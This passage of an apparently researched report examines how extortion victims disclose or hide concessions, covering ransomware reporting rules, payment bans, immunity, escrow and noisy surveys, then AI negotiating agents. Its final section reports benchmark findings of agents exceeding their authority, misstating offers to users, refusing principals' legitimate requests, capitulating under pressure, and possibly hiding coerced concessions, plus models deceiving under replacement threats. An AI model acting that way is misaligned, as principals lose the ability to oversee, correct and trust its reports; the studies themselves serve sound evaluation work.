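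The American infrastructure rule protects a victim's report but not the underlying incident, as one security executive pointed out to Poireault, so an agency that learned of the attack in some other way could still investigate. The protection also does not cover answers that CISA has to obtain by subpoena, which gives victims some reason to report before anyone asks.

### The first Australian figures

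Businesses above the turnover threshold reported at least 75 ransom payments in the first eight months of the Australian scheme, and critical infrastructure operators reported 19 more, according to iTnews' *Australia's big end of town is paying ransomware groups* (2026). The businesses filed between seven and 13 reports a month.

Nobody knows how many payments were made beyond the 94 reported. The Department of Home Affairs told iTnews that it expected the number of reports to rise as businesses became more familiar with the duty, which implies that some payers had not yet complied. For most of the period, until the end of 2025, the department limited enforcement to serious cases. It then moved to what its *Ransomware cyber extortion reporting survey* describes as a mix of education, compliance and enforcement.

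The count is incomplete, but at the same pace, 94 payments in eight months would come to about 141 in a year. PwC's *Annual Threat Dynamics 2026* (2026) reports that leak sites named 124 Australian victims of all sizes in 2025, up from 93 in 2024. Those sites mostly name victims who refused to pay, so officials have probably learned through the scheme about a large group of victims who would otherwise have stayed hidden.

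The public learned much less. The security firm Secolve obtained most of the numbers through a freedom of information request, and the law restricts the release of individual payment amounts. The Department of Home Affairs' *Ransomware payment reporting FAQ* tells payers that officials can use their reports only for purposes the Act permits. The reports therefore don't help a customer find out whether a particular supplier has paid.

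The fine alone is too small to persuade a company to report a payment if it expects reporting to do it serious harm. Suppose its managers see a 5 per cent chance that officials will discover an unreported payment, which makes the expected fine at most A$990. If they also see a 1 per cent chance that a report will leak and lose the company A$200,000 in business, the expected loss from reporting is A$2,000, and hiding the payment is cheaper. Compliance therefore depends heavily on whether companies trust the agency to keep reports secret, or prefer to obey the law anyway.

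Victims who must report in confidence also still have most of the same reasons to pay. A year after the Australian duty began, the security company Veeam surveyed more than 4,200 business leaders in Australia and five other countries, and found that Australian organisations were the most likely to pay (FBC News). Without a comparable survey from before the law, this finding doesn't show whether the duty changed anyone's decision.

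### What Britain plans, and what it dropped

The British government announced on 3 December 2026 that it would ban ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites BBC reporting that the ban would also cover extortion based only on stolen data, and that organisations that break it would face sanctions including fines. The government intends to put the measures into a National Security Bill, so they are not yet law.

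Medium and large organisations would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and send a second report after 28 days. The plan defines size as company law does, according to CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure*. An organisation outside the ban could still pay, but would have to tell the government within 24 hours of paying.

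The Cabinet Office says mandatory reporting will ensure that the government logs all ransomware cases. The requirement can't do that while small businesses are exempt, because they probably suffer most of the attacks, as they do in the Dutch estimates. The government will encourage them to report voluntarily. It is also spending £90 million to help small and medium-sized firms defend themselves and respond to attacks. Firms that report to the police can get help from specialist officers.

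In earlier versions of the plan, officials wanted every victim to report and considered making victims get a licence before paying (Martin (2026), *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*). In January 2025 the government proposed a "payment prevention regime" alongside the ban (Hansard (2025)). Victims not covered by the ban would have had to declare that they intended to pay. Officials could then have advised them, and blocked payments to criminals under sanctions. In July 2025 the government committed to developing this regime, but the December announcement did not mention it.

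The change matters because a report that arrives after the payment can't stop it. Sanctions law already forbids some ransoms, but British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026, according to Martin. Advance notice would have let them check the recipient before the victim paid, but it would also have put a government office under pressure to answer within hours. The head of the Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts from industry and government, doubted that the US Treasury had enough staff to reply in time under a similar American idea (Krebs on Security, 2021).

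British officials could still intervene informally. Negotiations can last for weeks, as Royal Mail's did, so a report made within 72 hours of discovering the attack will often arrive before any payment. If the police have a decryption key, they could offer it then, but they would have no power to make the victim delay payment.

### The ban as a commitment not to pay

A payment ban is meant to change what coercers expect. Lawmakers in North Carolina and Pennsylvania argued that hackers have no financial reason to attack an agency if they know the law forbids it to pay (*JD Supra's Not in My Backyard*). A manager who has promised never to pay may still do so when the computers stop working, but a ban makes paying an offence. It deters only coercers who know that it covers their target and believe that the target will obey it.

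In the model used earlier, a coercer attacks if the chance of payment times the ransom exceeds the cost of the attack. Suppose 30 per cent of targets would pay 100, and an attack costs 20. An attack on a random target brings in 30 on average, so it is worthwhile. Now suppose a law stops some targets from paying. If the coercer can tell which ones, it attacks only the others.

If the coercer can't tell which targets are under the ban, it considers only the average return from an attack. When a share s of targets is under the ban, that average is 30 × (1 − s), which stays above 20 until s reaches one third. At 10 per cent, the average is still 27, so the coercer keeps attacking everyone, and targets under the ban suffer the same attacks as before without the option of paying. If the ban covered more than a third of targets, the coercer would stop attacking altogether, which would also benefit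 organisations that are free to pay.

Britain's ban is likely to fall on the wrong side of that threshold for attackers who don't choose their targets. In 2025 the think tank RUSI held a workshop of 38 people, mostly senior figures from industry. Zorz reports that some participants doubted a ban would greatly reduce attacks, because most attackers are opportunistic and do not single out the UK. They also thought British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world's total. The organisations covered by the ban would be an even smaller share.

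But a hospital or a council is easy to recognise, and an opportunistic gang usually finds out whom it has attacked and can then decide whether to continue. By then it has already paid for the break-in. If locking the files and demanding a ransom of 100 costs only another 2, it is worth continuing whenever the chance of payment exceeds 2 per cent. The ban therefore protects a hospital only if the gang is almost sure the hospital won't find a way to pay. Even then, the gang may be able to sell any data it has stolen.

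Private infrastructure operators are harder for attackers to recognise. The government says it will tell organisations that they count as critical infrastructure but will not publish a full list, for security reasons. A government spokesperson did not respond when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether it covers a victim. Britain publicly recognises 13 infrastructure sectors, but CircleID notes that nobody yet knows which internet providers, cloud platforms and data centres the ban would cover.

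Without a published list of the operators covered by the ban, any firm can claim that it is forbidden to pay, so the gang can't rely on the claim. An operator under the ban might show the gang its official notice, if the law allows that, but the gang would have to judge whether the document was genuine, and by then it would already be inside the network. A published list would solve this problem, but it would also reveal to hostile states which sites the government considers most important. The government could reduce that risk by publishing a broad rule instead, such as a ban on payments by every electricity supplier above a certain size. Attackers could then identify the firms from public information.

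Exemptions also weaken the commitment, because an attacker who knows about one has a reason to make the damage bad enough to qualify. The case for an exemption is that people might die if a hospital or a water company could not recover. Security minister Dan Jarvis said in 2025 that the British ban would have national security exemptions, according to *Infosecurity Magazine's UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*. Respondents to the public consultation were split on exceptions, with 43 per cent in favour and 40 per cent against (Hanson (2025)). A bill in Pennsylvania would have let the governor authorise payment after declaring a disaster emergency.

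### Whether a ban drives payments into hiding

A ban on ransom payments gives victims who pay anyway a stronger reason to hide it, because they have committed an offence. *IBM's Should there be a total ban on ransomware payments?* raises this objection and adds that criminals could then blackmail the victim over the payment. The gang would have proof in its chat records, and a victim who might otherwise have gone to the police for help would have to admit the offence to them.

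Payments may also shift to someone outside the ban. *TechRepublic's UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* quotes a warning that people will try to work around the British ban unless it also covers managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computer systems. Consultation respondents had mixed views on extending it to suppliers (*Taylor Wessing's The UK's plans to tackle ransomware*). If a hospital's IT contractor may lawfully pay to unlock the hospital's files, the hospital can repay the contractor through a higher bill.

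One reply is that a ban on payments can push a larger share of them into hiding and still reduce the number of hidden payments. Suppose that 100 organisations would pay without a ban, and 60 of them would hide it. Suppose also that under a ban, everyone who still pays hides it. If the ban stops half of the payments, 50 hidden payments remain. If it stops only a fifth, 80 remain. The number of hidden payments falls only if the ban stops more than 40% of payments, which is the share that victims would have disclosed without it.

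There is some reason to expect the ban to prevent a good share of payments by public bodies. A council that wants to pay secretly has to get the money past its finance staff, its bank and later its auditors, any of whom could expose it. Even Uber's disguised payment came out after a change of chief executive. The prospect of later blackmail should also make managers more reluctant to pay. The case is weaker for a private infrastructure operator, which may have fewer outsiders checking its spending.

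The Ransomware Task Force's *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (2024) accepted that a ban on payments could eventually reduce crime, because attackers want profit. But the task force's co-chairs thought a ban under the conditions at the time would probably make things worse for victims and society, and they proposed steps to take first. The British plan answers part of their concern because it is narrower than a general ban and includes money for defence. However, that money goes to small and medium-sized businesses, while the ban falls mainly on public bodies.

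### What American states have tried

North Carolina was the first US state to forbid public bodies from paying ransoms, and Florida followed on 1 July 2022. North Carolina's law covers the whole public sector, including schools and the state university, while Florida's excludes educational institutions (StateScoop). North Carolina also forbids agencies from communicating with the attacker. Florida appears to let them communicate to learn about the attack or delay the publication of stolen data, according to Mondaq's *Florida follows North Carolina in prohibiting state agencies from paying ransoms*. Banning communication prevents agencies from giving in under pressure while negotiating, but also from stalling for time as Royal Mail did.

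The evidence on whether these bans worked is poor. The Ransomware Task Force contends that attacks have not decreased in the two states. Brett Callow, a threat analyst at the security company Emsisoft who favours a complete ban, says this is not an argument against a complete ban because the state bans are so limited in scope (K-12 Dive). His objection is reasonable, since a gang that attacks organisations worldwide may not know about North Carolina's law. But Britain's ban may fail to deter attackers for the same reason if they can't tell whom it covers.

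A count of attacks in Florida is a poor test of its ban on payments by public bodies. If attacks doubled elsewhere in the country and stayed level in Florida, the ban might have worked well, so researchers have to compare Florida's public bodies with similar ones in states that allow payment. Florida's law also required state agencies and local governments to report an attack within 12 hours, so recorded attacks could have risen while actual attacks fell. Reported payments could drop to zero either because public bodies had stopped paying or because they had stopped admitting it. To tell which, researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the payers, such as cryptocurrency records or a gang's leaked files.

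Since 30 September 2025, Ohio has instead let its counties, cities, school districts and other local bodies approve a ransom only in a public meeting, according to *Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments* (2025). Supporters said this would protect taxpayers' money transparently, while some local government groups objected on practical grounds and on principle. Having to defend a payment in front of voters may discourage some officials from paying. But the attacker can follow the meeting too, and if a town votes to pay, other coercers can learn of it from the news.

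## Immunity, escrow and other ways to make reporting safe

Laws that require victims to report penalize silence but do little to make reporting safer. A victim who comes forward may be admitting to a crime, find that nobody else backs her up, or suffer the coercer's revenge. Economists and legal scholars have designed ways of reporting that reduce these risks, though most send the report to an authority rather than to others who deal with the coercer.

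### Immunity for people who paid

When paying a bribe is a crime, the payer and the official both want to hide it. Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed to set them against each other in *Why, for a Class of Bribes, the Act of Giving a Bribe* (2011). He wanted to make it legal to pay a "harassment bribe", one that an official demands for something the payer is already owed, such as a tax refund. Taking the bribe would remain a crime. If the old law fined each side x, the official would now pay 2x and the payer nothing, and a convicted official would have to return the bribe.

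With the refund, the payer gains from getting the official convicted, so she may photograph the handover or note the banknotes' serial numbers. An official who expects this has good reason not to ask for a bribe. The immunity has to exist beforehand, because a later pardon can't influence the official's decision.

Indian law at the time already gave some protection to payers who testified against an official. But in 2008 a Delhi court limited it to people who had paid unwillingly and in order to trap the official, which excluded someone who paid only to get her refund.

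Basu acknowledged that people who deal with the same officials repeatedly would lose credibility with them by informing, and that officials would be open to blackmail and false charges. The economist Jean Drèze complained that the proposal did not explain how courts would tell harassment bribes from other bribes (Dreze (2011), in *The bribing game*). He also thought that immunity would make bribery morally acceptable and discourage people from refusing to pay, and that people would be afraid to report an official who might stay in office.

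*Letting the Briber Go Free* (Abbink, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2013) tested some of these objections with 360 students in Hyderabad, half playing officials and half citizens. Each pair played once. The official could leave the citizen alone, in which case both received 500 rupees, or demand a bribe of up to 200. A citizen who refused ended up with 50 rupees. One who paid could also report the demand, which raised the chance of a conviction from 5 to 40 per cent.

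If the demand is 150 rupees and both sides are liable, a citizen who pays quietly can expect 295 rupees, while one who pays and reports can expect 260, because a conviction brings her a fine too. With immunity and a refund, she can expect about 308 rupees if she pays quietly and 360 if she pays and reports.

The citizens wrote down in advance how they would respond to every possible demand. Immunity raised the share of responses in which they paid and reported it from 25 to 59 per cent, and cut the share in which they paid without reporting from 58 to 19 per cent. They refused about as often with immunity as without it, which is some evidence against Drèze's fear that immunity would discourage refusals. Even without immunity, citizens tended to report the largest demands, though doing so cost them money.

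| Version | Officials who demanded a bribe, out of 45 | Average demand (rupees) |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides liable | 17 (38%) | 152 |
| Immunity and refund for the citizen | 11 (24%) | 135 |
| The same, but the official can retaliate | 17 (38%) | 149 |
| Immunity without a refund, and the official can retaliate | 12 (27%) | 148 |

Where retaliation was possible, an official who escaped conviction could spend 50 rupees to make the citizen who had reported them lose 150. When a refund was on offer, 44 per cent of officials did so, although they gained nothing by it. More citizens then paid without reporting than under immunity alone. At that rate of retaliation, reporting a demand of more than about 115 rupees would still have left citizens better off on average, but they did not know the rate.

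The effect on officials is less certain. The drop from 17 to 11 could be due to chance. If retaliation revived bribery, demands should also have been common in the version without a refund, where citizens had the least reason to report, but only 12 officials made one. Abbink and colleagues infer that immunity deters some officials even in the hardest conditions, but groups of 45 are too small to confirm this.

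Immunity can also backfire. Abbink and colleagues cite an experiment by Engel, Görg and Yu on bribes for favours the payer is not entitled to, in which punishing only the official led to more bribery. Both sides still wanted to hide the favour. Dufwenberg and Spagnolo modelled Basu's proposal and concluded that its success depends on the quality of a country's institutions, and that it works better where officials are under pressure to perform and reporting places very little burden on citizens.

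Basu's argument is strongest when the official can no longer threaten the citizen after she gets her refund. A gang that still holds stolen data, or a software company whose system a clinic uses every day, can still punish a victim who reports, even long after the payment. Immunity from sanctions law would remove one reason ransomware victims hide their payments, but they would still fear a leak.

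### Sealed reports that wait for a match

A victim with nothing to fear from the law may still not want to be the only accuser. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed letting her file a complaint with an intermediary, who keeps it sealed until somebody else accuses the same party and then forwards both complaints to the authorities. Ayres and Unkovic were thinking mainly of sexual harassment at universities, but they suggested using the method for corporate and government wrongdoing too.

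Suppose a supplier has extorted five customers who do not know about one another. If each would speak out alone with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. Now suppose that each would file a sealed report with probability 0.3, and that two reports trigger release. Subtracting the chance that nobody files and the chance that exactly one customer does gives

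1 − 0.7⁵ − 5 × 0.3 × 0.7⁴ = 0.47

The escrow doubles the chance that the authorities hear about the extortion. But in another 36 per cent of cases exactly one customer files, and her report stays sealed. Requiring three reports would cut the chance of release to 16 per cent, which is worse than no escrow. The escrow also does slightly worse than no escrow when there are only two victims, and if a sole victim relies on it, her report will never reach the authorities.

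Ayres and Unkovic's own simulation shows a smaller benefit. They assumed that 10 per cent of victims would complain directly without an escrow, that 5 per cent of those would switch to it, and that it would attract 15 per cent of the victims who would otherwise stay silent. For harassers with one to four victims, the escrow raised the chance of an investigation from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent. About three quarters of the sealed reports went unmatched. The inputs were guesses gathered informally from professors and students. If 30 per cent of the direct complainants switched instead of 5 per cent, the escrow would slightly reduce the number of investigations.

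To limit this loss, Ayres and Unkovic would let a victim turn her sealed report into an ordinary complaint at any time. Even if she waits years, investigators will have an account that she wrote soon after the events.

An escrow makes copied accusations less likely, since someone who files does not know whether an earlier report exists. Two independent accounts that agree in detail therefore support each other. But people can collude, and someone could file a false report to find out whether others have complained. Ayres and Unkovic would verify depositors' identities and stop them from withdrawing a report for a year or two. They would also let anyone who expects a false accusation deposit their own version, since the accused might otherwise have to answer a detailed old record from memory.

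False reports are also more likely to add up against an honest party that deals with many others. If each customer of an honest supplier has a 1 per cent chance of filing a false report, the chance of at least two is about 0.1 per cent with five customers but 60 per cent with 200. The trigger therefore needs to be higher for a large firm, which leaves more true reports without a match.

Anonymous reports don't have to wait for a match, but investigators find it harder to check them or ask for details. In 2010 a Yale committee on sexual misconduct decided against inviting them, partly because it worried that doing so would discourage people from giving their names in confidence.

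Ransomware victims would have particular trouble using an escrow, because the intermediary has to recognise when two reports concern the same attacker, and affiliates change gangs and gangs change their names. If the reports mentioned payments, the escrow's records would also identify victims who had paid, which would be valuable to any coercer who broke in.

### Adding noise to protect the reporter

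Neither immunity nor an escrow helps much if the coercer can guess who talked as soon as an inspector arrives. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this problem with a coercer who can't see reports but can see whether the authorities act, and who threatens to punish the potential reporter if they do.

Suppose a supplier has extorted only one customer. An inspection would cost the supplier $100,000, and punishing the customer severely enough to deter her from reporting would cost it $50,000. If the authorities inspect only after a report, an inspection proves that she reported it. The supplier threatens to punish her if an inspector comes, so she stays silent and no inspector comes. The threat costs nothing because the supplier never has to carry it out.

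Now suppose the authorities inspect with probability 0.6 after a report and 0.45 without one. If the supplier had thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the customer would report, an inspection should raise its estimate only to 36 per cent. To keep her silent, it would have to punish her after every inspection, including those she did nothing to cause. Its expected cost with the threat is

0.45 × ($100,000 + $50,000) = $67,500

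If it makes no threat and she reports, its expected cost is

0.6 × $100,000 = $60,000

The supplier does better without the threat, so she can report.

In general, let σ₁ be the chance of an inspection after a report, σ₀ the chance without one, D the cost of an inspection to the coercer and k the cost of punishing the reporter. The threat is not worth making if

σ₀(D + k) > σ₁D

In the example, σ₀ must be more than two thirds of σ₁. The authorities therefore lose accuracy, since they ignore 40 per cent of reports and inspect 45 per cent of the suppliers that nobody has reported. They lose more accuracy when punishing the customer costs the supplier less. If it cost only $10,000, σ₀ would have to be at least 91 per cent of σ₁, and a report would hardly change what the authorities did.

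Random checks an authority already carries out could supply some of this noise. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, set out to study whether random audits encourage whistleblowing, partly by letting whistleblowers plausibly deny having triggered an audit.

A survey can protect people in a similar way if a computer records a fixed share of the "no" answers as "yes", a method called hard garbling. Nobody who sees a "yes" in the records can then tell whether the person gave that answer. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tried this in a phone survey for a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023). According to VoxDev, they questioned 2,245 workers about their direct supervisors and randomly chose which workers had the protection.

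| Behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Reported with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | about 5.9% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | about 6.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | about 14.4% |

Researchers can correct the totals because they know how much noise they added. Suppose 60 of 1,000 workers answer "yes", and the computer changes 20 per cent of the other 940 answers. The records then show 60 + 188 = 248 "yes" answers, or 24.8 per cent. The true rate is

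(0.248 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.06

The estimate is less precise, however. If each "no" is randomly changed or kept, independently of the others, the margin of error grows from about 1.5 percentage points to 3.3. Only 60 of the 248 recorded complaints are real, so a manager could not fairly discipline anyone because of a single recorded complaint.

In a later summary of the study, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues report that neither building rapport with the workers nor removing the information that identified their teams increased reporting.

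An older method, randomised response, relies on respondents to add the noise themselves. For example, they might roll a die and have to answer "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth. But a frightened worker can ignore the die and answer "no", so in theory the method works no better than asking directly. In laboratory experiments, however, Chassang and Zehnder (2024) found in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that both randomised response and hard garbling worked better than direct questions. Further experiments in the 2019 version of their paper suggest that the advantage of randomised response fades once people can learn from what happened to others, while hard garbling keeps working.

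Some laboratory participants made false accusations. Deniability protects liars as well as victims, so the higher reporting rates in Bangladesh may include a few false reports.

### Which designs would warn other counterparts

A supplier's other customers would learn little from most of these designs as their authors proposed them.

| Design | Cost of speaking that it reduces | Who learns of the extortion | How other counterparts might learn |
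|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Prosecution | Police and courts | A public trial |
| Escrow | Being the only accuser | An authority, after a match | The intermediary publishes matched cases or totals |
| Noise | Revenge | An authority, which can't be sure of any single report | The authority publishes totals |
| Anonymous public board | Being recognised | Anyone who reads it | Directly, though false posts may mislead them |

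Ayres and Unkovic favour publishing the number of sealed reports about a large employer, but not about a small group, because a harasser who saw the count rise soon after an incident could guess who had filed.

Noisy totals could be published under the same restriction. Suppose a regulator asks a supplier's 100 customers whether it has extorted them, and randomly changes about a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". An honest supplier would have about 20 complaints, and seldom more than 28. A supplier that has extorted 30 customers, half of whom admit it, would have about 32. That total would give other customers good reason to be wary of the supplier without exposing any of the 15 who spoke. With only five customers, the random changes would make it too hard to tell an extorting supplier from an honest one.

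An escrow that publishes matched reports would still let a coercer safely extort one victim. The supplier described earlier gains $10 million from each customer it extorts and loses the equivalent of $45 million if the others find out. If every victim filed and the intermediary published every match, the supplier could safely extort one customer but would lose money by extorting a second. If each victim filed with probability 0.3, the escrow would not deter the supplier from extorting even five customers, since it would gain $50 million and expect to lose about $21 million.

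## Whether AI agents and their principals would disclose a coerced concession

Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to buy parts. A supplier's agent threatens to stop deliveries the supplier is already contracted to make unless the manufacturer pays 10 per cent more, and the manufacturer's agent agrees. The supplier's other customers will hear of this only if the agent tells the manufacturer, its principal, and the manufacturer then tells someone else. Researchers have begun to test how agents treat their principals under pressure, but the only evidence on whether the manufacturer would tell anyone comes from human victims.

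### What the principal can see

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that economists' models of employers and employees also fit AI agents. An agent works from a limited amount of text, which its supervisor does not automatically see. Its aims are hard to read from the numbers inside the model, and its explanation of a decision may be a tidied account composed afterwards. Economists call it moral hazard when the principal cannot observe what the agent does. An example would be a buying agent that gives in to a threat and then reports only that "the supplier raised its prices".

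Whether an agent would disclose a coerced concession depends partly on what its training rewards. Suppose a developer deducts 10 points for each concession an agent reports and 30 for each hidden one it discovers, but discovers only one in five. Hiding a concession then loses the agent six points on average, so training favours hiding. To make reporting the better choice, the developer has to raise the penalty for hiding above 50 points or check enough logs to find more than a third of hidden concessions.

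Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which AI models deceived people, but many of those models had conflicting goals or were threatened with replacement. A buying agent in an ordinary negotiation might report a threat because nothing in its training discouraged doing so.

### Tests of agents that bargain for a user

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test of agents that negotiate for a user over things like refunds, medical bills and second-hand goods. Its 1,764 scenarios pair each of 252 situations with seven versions of the other side. The user sets a limit that the agent must never go below and a higher threshold above which it may accept offers on its own. The agent must ask the user about any offer in between. For example, an agent seeking a refund might be free to accept $200 but have to ask about $170 and refuse $140. The other side follows fixed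 rules, so every agent faces the same opponents.

Liu ran 17 open-weight models on 1,435 of the scenarios. To pass, an agent had to reach the right outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. The best model passed 75 per cent of the time and the four weakest 6 to 8 per cent, while a simple program following careful rules passed 92 per cent. Of the agreements the models reached, 48 per cent broke at least one of these duties, so a user can't assume that an agent kept to them just because it completed a deal.

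| What the agent did | How often | What the user would know |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an offer or shared a document without the approval it needed | 2–23% of episodes, depending on the model | Nothing until afterwards |
| Asked the user to approve an amount the other side had not offered | 0–27%, and at most 7% for all but one model | Possibly a false version of the offer |
| Escalated when an institution stonewalled | 56% of those episodes | Not necessarily anything, since the agent appealed to the institution |

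The figures for unoffered amounts may overstate dishonesty, because they include agents asking permission to make a counter-proposal. None of the measures covers what an agent tells its user after the deal is done. The tactics are also milder than extortion. They include low offers, false deadlines, invented rules and instructions hidden in messages, but no explicit threats of harm. The results therefore show that some agents leave users uninformed under ordinary pressure, but not whether a threat would make this worse.

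A rule enforced by software may be more reliable than an instruction to be loyal. On one model, Liu tested a code check that blocked binding steps unless the user had approved them, which prevented nearly all the unauthorised agreements. A written checklist of duties did not significantly change the pass rate. A code check like this would let the manufacturer learn of an unusual price rise before agreeing to it, though perhaps not that a threat was behind it.

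*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests more directly for capitulation, or abandoning the principal's position under pressure, among other failures. Its benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 items in which an agent deals with both its principal and a counterparty. In the paper's example of capitulation, a car seller has told her agent that she wants at least $12,000. The buyer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts.

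Of 13 models, nine had harm rates below 20 per cent, three had rates between 53.6 and 75.3 per cent, and one fell between these groups. The harm score counts leaks and refusals of the principal's own requests as well as capitulation, so these rates do not measure capitulation alone. The three worst models failed mainly by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67 per cent of runs on the core items, while they leaked information in only 3 per cent. One such failure is refusing to summarise the principal's own notes for her, as if they were secret from her. An agent that does this might also refuse, out of misplaced caution, to tell its principal what a coercer had said.

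Li and Shi attribute capitulation to a tendency, learned in training, to defer to whoever is speaking. If they are right, an agent that has given in to a supplier may also defer to its principal when asked what happened. It might answer frankly if the principal wants the facts, or play down the threat if the principal wants good news.

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, found that when AI reviewers approved a request after a threat, they never gave the threat as their reason. This does not prove that they concealed anything, since the threat may not have caused the approval.

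Smith and colleagues also had pairs of AI assistants negotiate a meeting time for their users. The first assistant got its preferred slot in 2.7 per cent of runs when told to negotiate fairly and in 53.5 per cent when told to use coercion, but 44.7 per cent of the coercion runs ended with no meeting. Deception worked better, securing the slot in 69.7 per cent of runs, with 13.4 per cent ending in no meeting. The coercion runs allowed fewer turns, which may have increased the number that ended with no meeting.

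A user would see an inconvenient appointment in the calendar if the assistant gave in to a threat, and no appointment if it held out. In either case, the user would learn of the threat only if the assistant mentioned it. The experiment scored the time the assistants agreed on, not what they told their users.

### Whether the principal tells anyone else

Nobody has run comparable tests on principals, so their behavior has to be inferred from that of human victims. The principal usually controls publication. An agent that posted the supplier's threat online without permission could reveal its principal's business, and Liu counts disclosing a user's sensitive information as a breach of duty. A loyal agent would therefore tell the manufacturer about the threat and let it decide whether to publish.

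The manufacturer then has much the same reasons to stay silent as any other victim. A household whose agent overpaid a phone bill will probably tell no one, like the freelancer who restored her files and saw no reason to mention it. A listed company has investors to worry about. Using an agent may make disclosure slightly easier, because managers can blame the software instead of themselves. But it may also make extortion harder to notice. If an agent handles 1,000 purchases a month and gives up an extra $50 in ten of them, the $500 loss is unlikely to prompt an investigation.

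Proving a threat should be easier for AI agents than for human victims, who may have only the memory of a telephone call, because an agent's conversation is already in writing. If the supplier's agent adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, the manufacturer can prove who sent the threat. The identifiers that Hammond and colleagues propose could then connect the threat to that agent's other dealings. Without a signature, the supplier can claim that the manufacturer edited the log. Coercers would probably respond by hinting, or by making the threat through another channel.

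Publishing a whole log can be expensive, though. In tests, Liu's rule-following program secured on average 70 per cent of the possible gain above the user's limit, but the gain fell to zero when the program added one sentence stating that limit. A firm that published its agent's full conversation might reveal its limit to its next supplier, so it would do better to publish only the coercer's signed messages.

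Easy proof would also help firms that refuse to pay. In the earlier model of repeat targeting, when outsiders can see that an attack happened, silence exposes a payer once more than about 36 per cent of refusers announce their refusal. Few human victims do this. Agents could publish signed refusals automatically, which would make it harder for firms that paid to pass as refusers by staying silent.

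### When many copies share one policy

Copies of an AI model with the same instructions tend to respond alike to the same threat, so admitting that one agent gave in also reveals how the other copies are likely to respond, whereas a company that admits paying a ransom mainly reveals something about itself.

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same buying agent, an attack costs a coercer 40, and a successful one brings in 100. Coercers who estimate a 30 per cent chance of success leave all the firms alone. If one firm admits that its agent gave in, and coercers raise their estimate to 80 per cent, all 1,000 firms become worth attacking. Most of the harm falls on the other 999 firms and the company that sells the agent. The seller therefore has a strong reason to discourage disclosure, perhaps through its contracts.

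Silence protects these firms less than the seller might hope. The first coercer already knows the threat worked and can repeat it against the others. If the model's weights are public, as they were for all the models in Liu's test, anyone can also study a private copy without waiting for a victim to disclose a concession.

However, copies of the same model can behave differently under different instructions. One model Liu tested reached agreements in 59 per cent of scenarios with its ordinary instructions, but in only 26 per cent with the loyalty rules from PrincipalBench. A coercer who knows that one firm's agent gave in therefore still has to guess how another firm has instructed its own.

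A developer can also repair a policy before anyone discloses its weakness. The manufacturer would report the episode privately to the seller and publish only after the seller had retrained the agent or added an approval check. Software companies often make a similar request, asking people who find security flaws to wait for a fix before disclosing them. If the repair cuts the chance of success to 10 per cent, an attack that costs 40 brings in only 10 on average, so coercers have no reason to try it.

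But some firms may keep the old version. If coercers can't tell which ones, attacks become worthwhile again once about 43 per cent of firms haven't updated. At that point the average chance of success is back up to 40 per cent. Coercers must also believe the repair worked, so the developer may need to let outsiders test it.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that splitting one target into many agents may make extortion harder if they coordinate perfectly, since each has less to give and all can retaliate. If they don't coordinate, a coercer can threaten them one at a time. A seller of agents that collected reports from all 1,000 firms could help them coordinate by warning them as soon as two reported the same supplier. The supplier's customers that used other companies' agents would not get the warning.

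### The commitment race and the reply from reputation

*The Commitment Races problem* attributes commitment races to agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and do not care who started a dispute. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will itself give in to credible threats unless its reputation matters more. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before thinking it through.

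Even purely defensive commitments can lead to conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but judge fairness differently, one by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 units of computing power, and the second can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33. If the first insists on 67 and the second treats any demand above 50 as bullying, they end up in a fight neither intended.

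The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gives a simpler example, in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Promising to back down if the demands are incompatible may not help, because each system may fear that the other will exploit the promise by demanding more.

Critics reply that a sensible agent can make such demands unprofitable. If two agents are splitting $10 and one insists on $6, the other can accept slightly less than five times out of six. The demand then earns slightly less on average than the $5 from an even split. This works only if the demanding agent knows about the policy before it commits, which a public record of past refusals would help with. The two sides may also still disagree about what is fair.

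The counterargument from reputation is that an agent that bullies one counterpart loses its business with the others. Current models do reason about commitment and reputation. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85 per cent of games, Gemini in 71 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 62 per cent. But considering reputation did not always make the models more restrained. Gemini treated its reputation for unpredictability as an asset, and GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for passivity when it faced a deadline.

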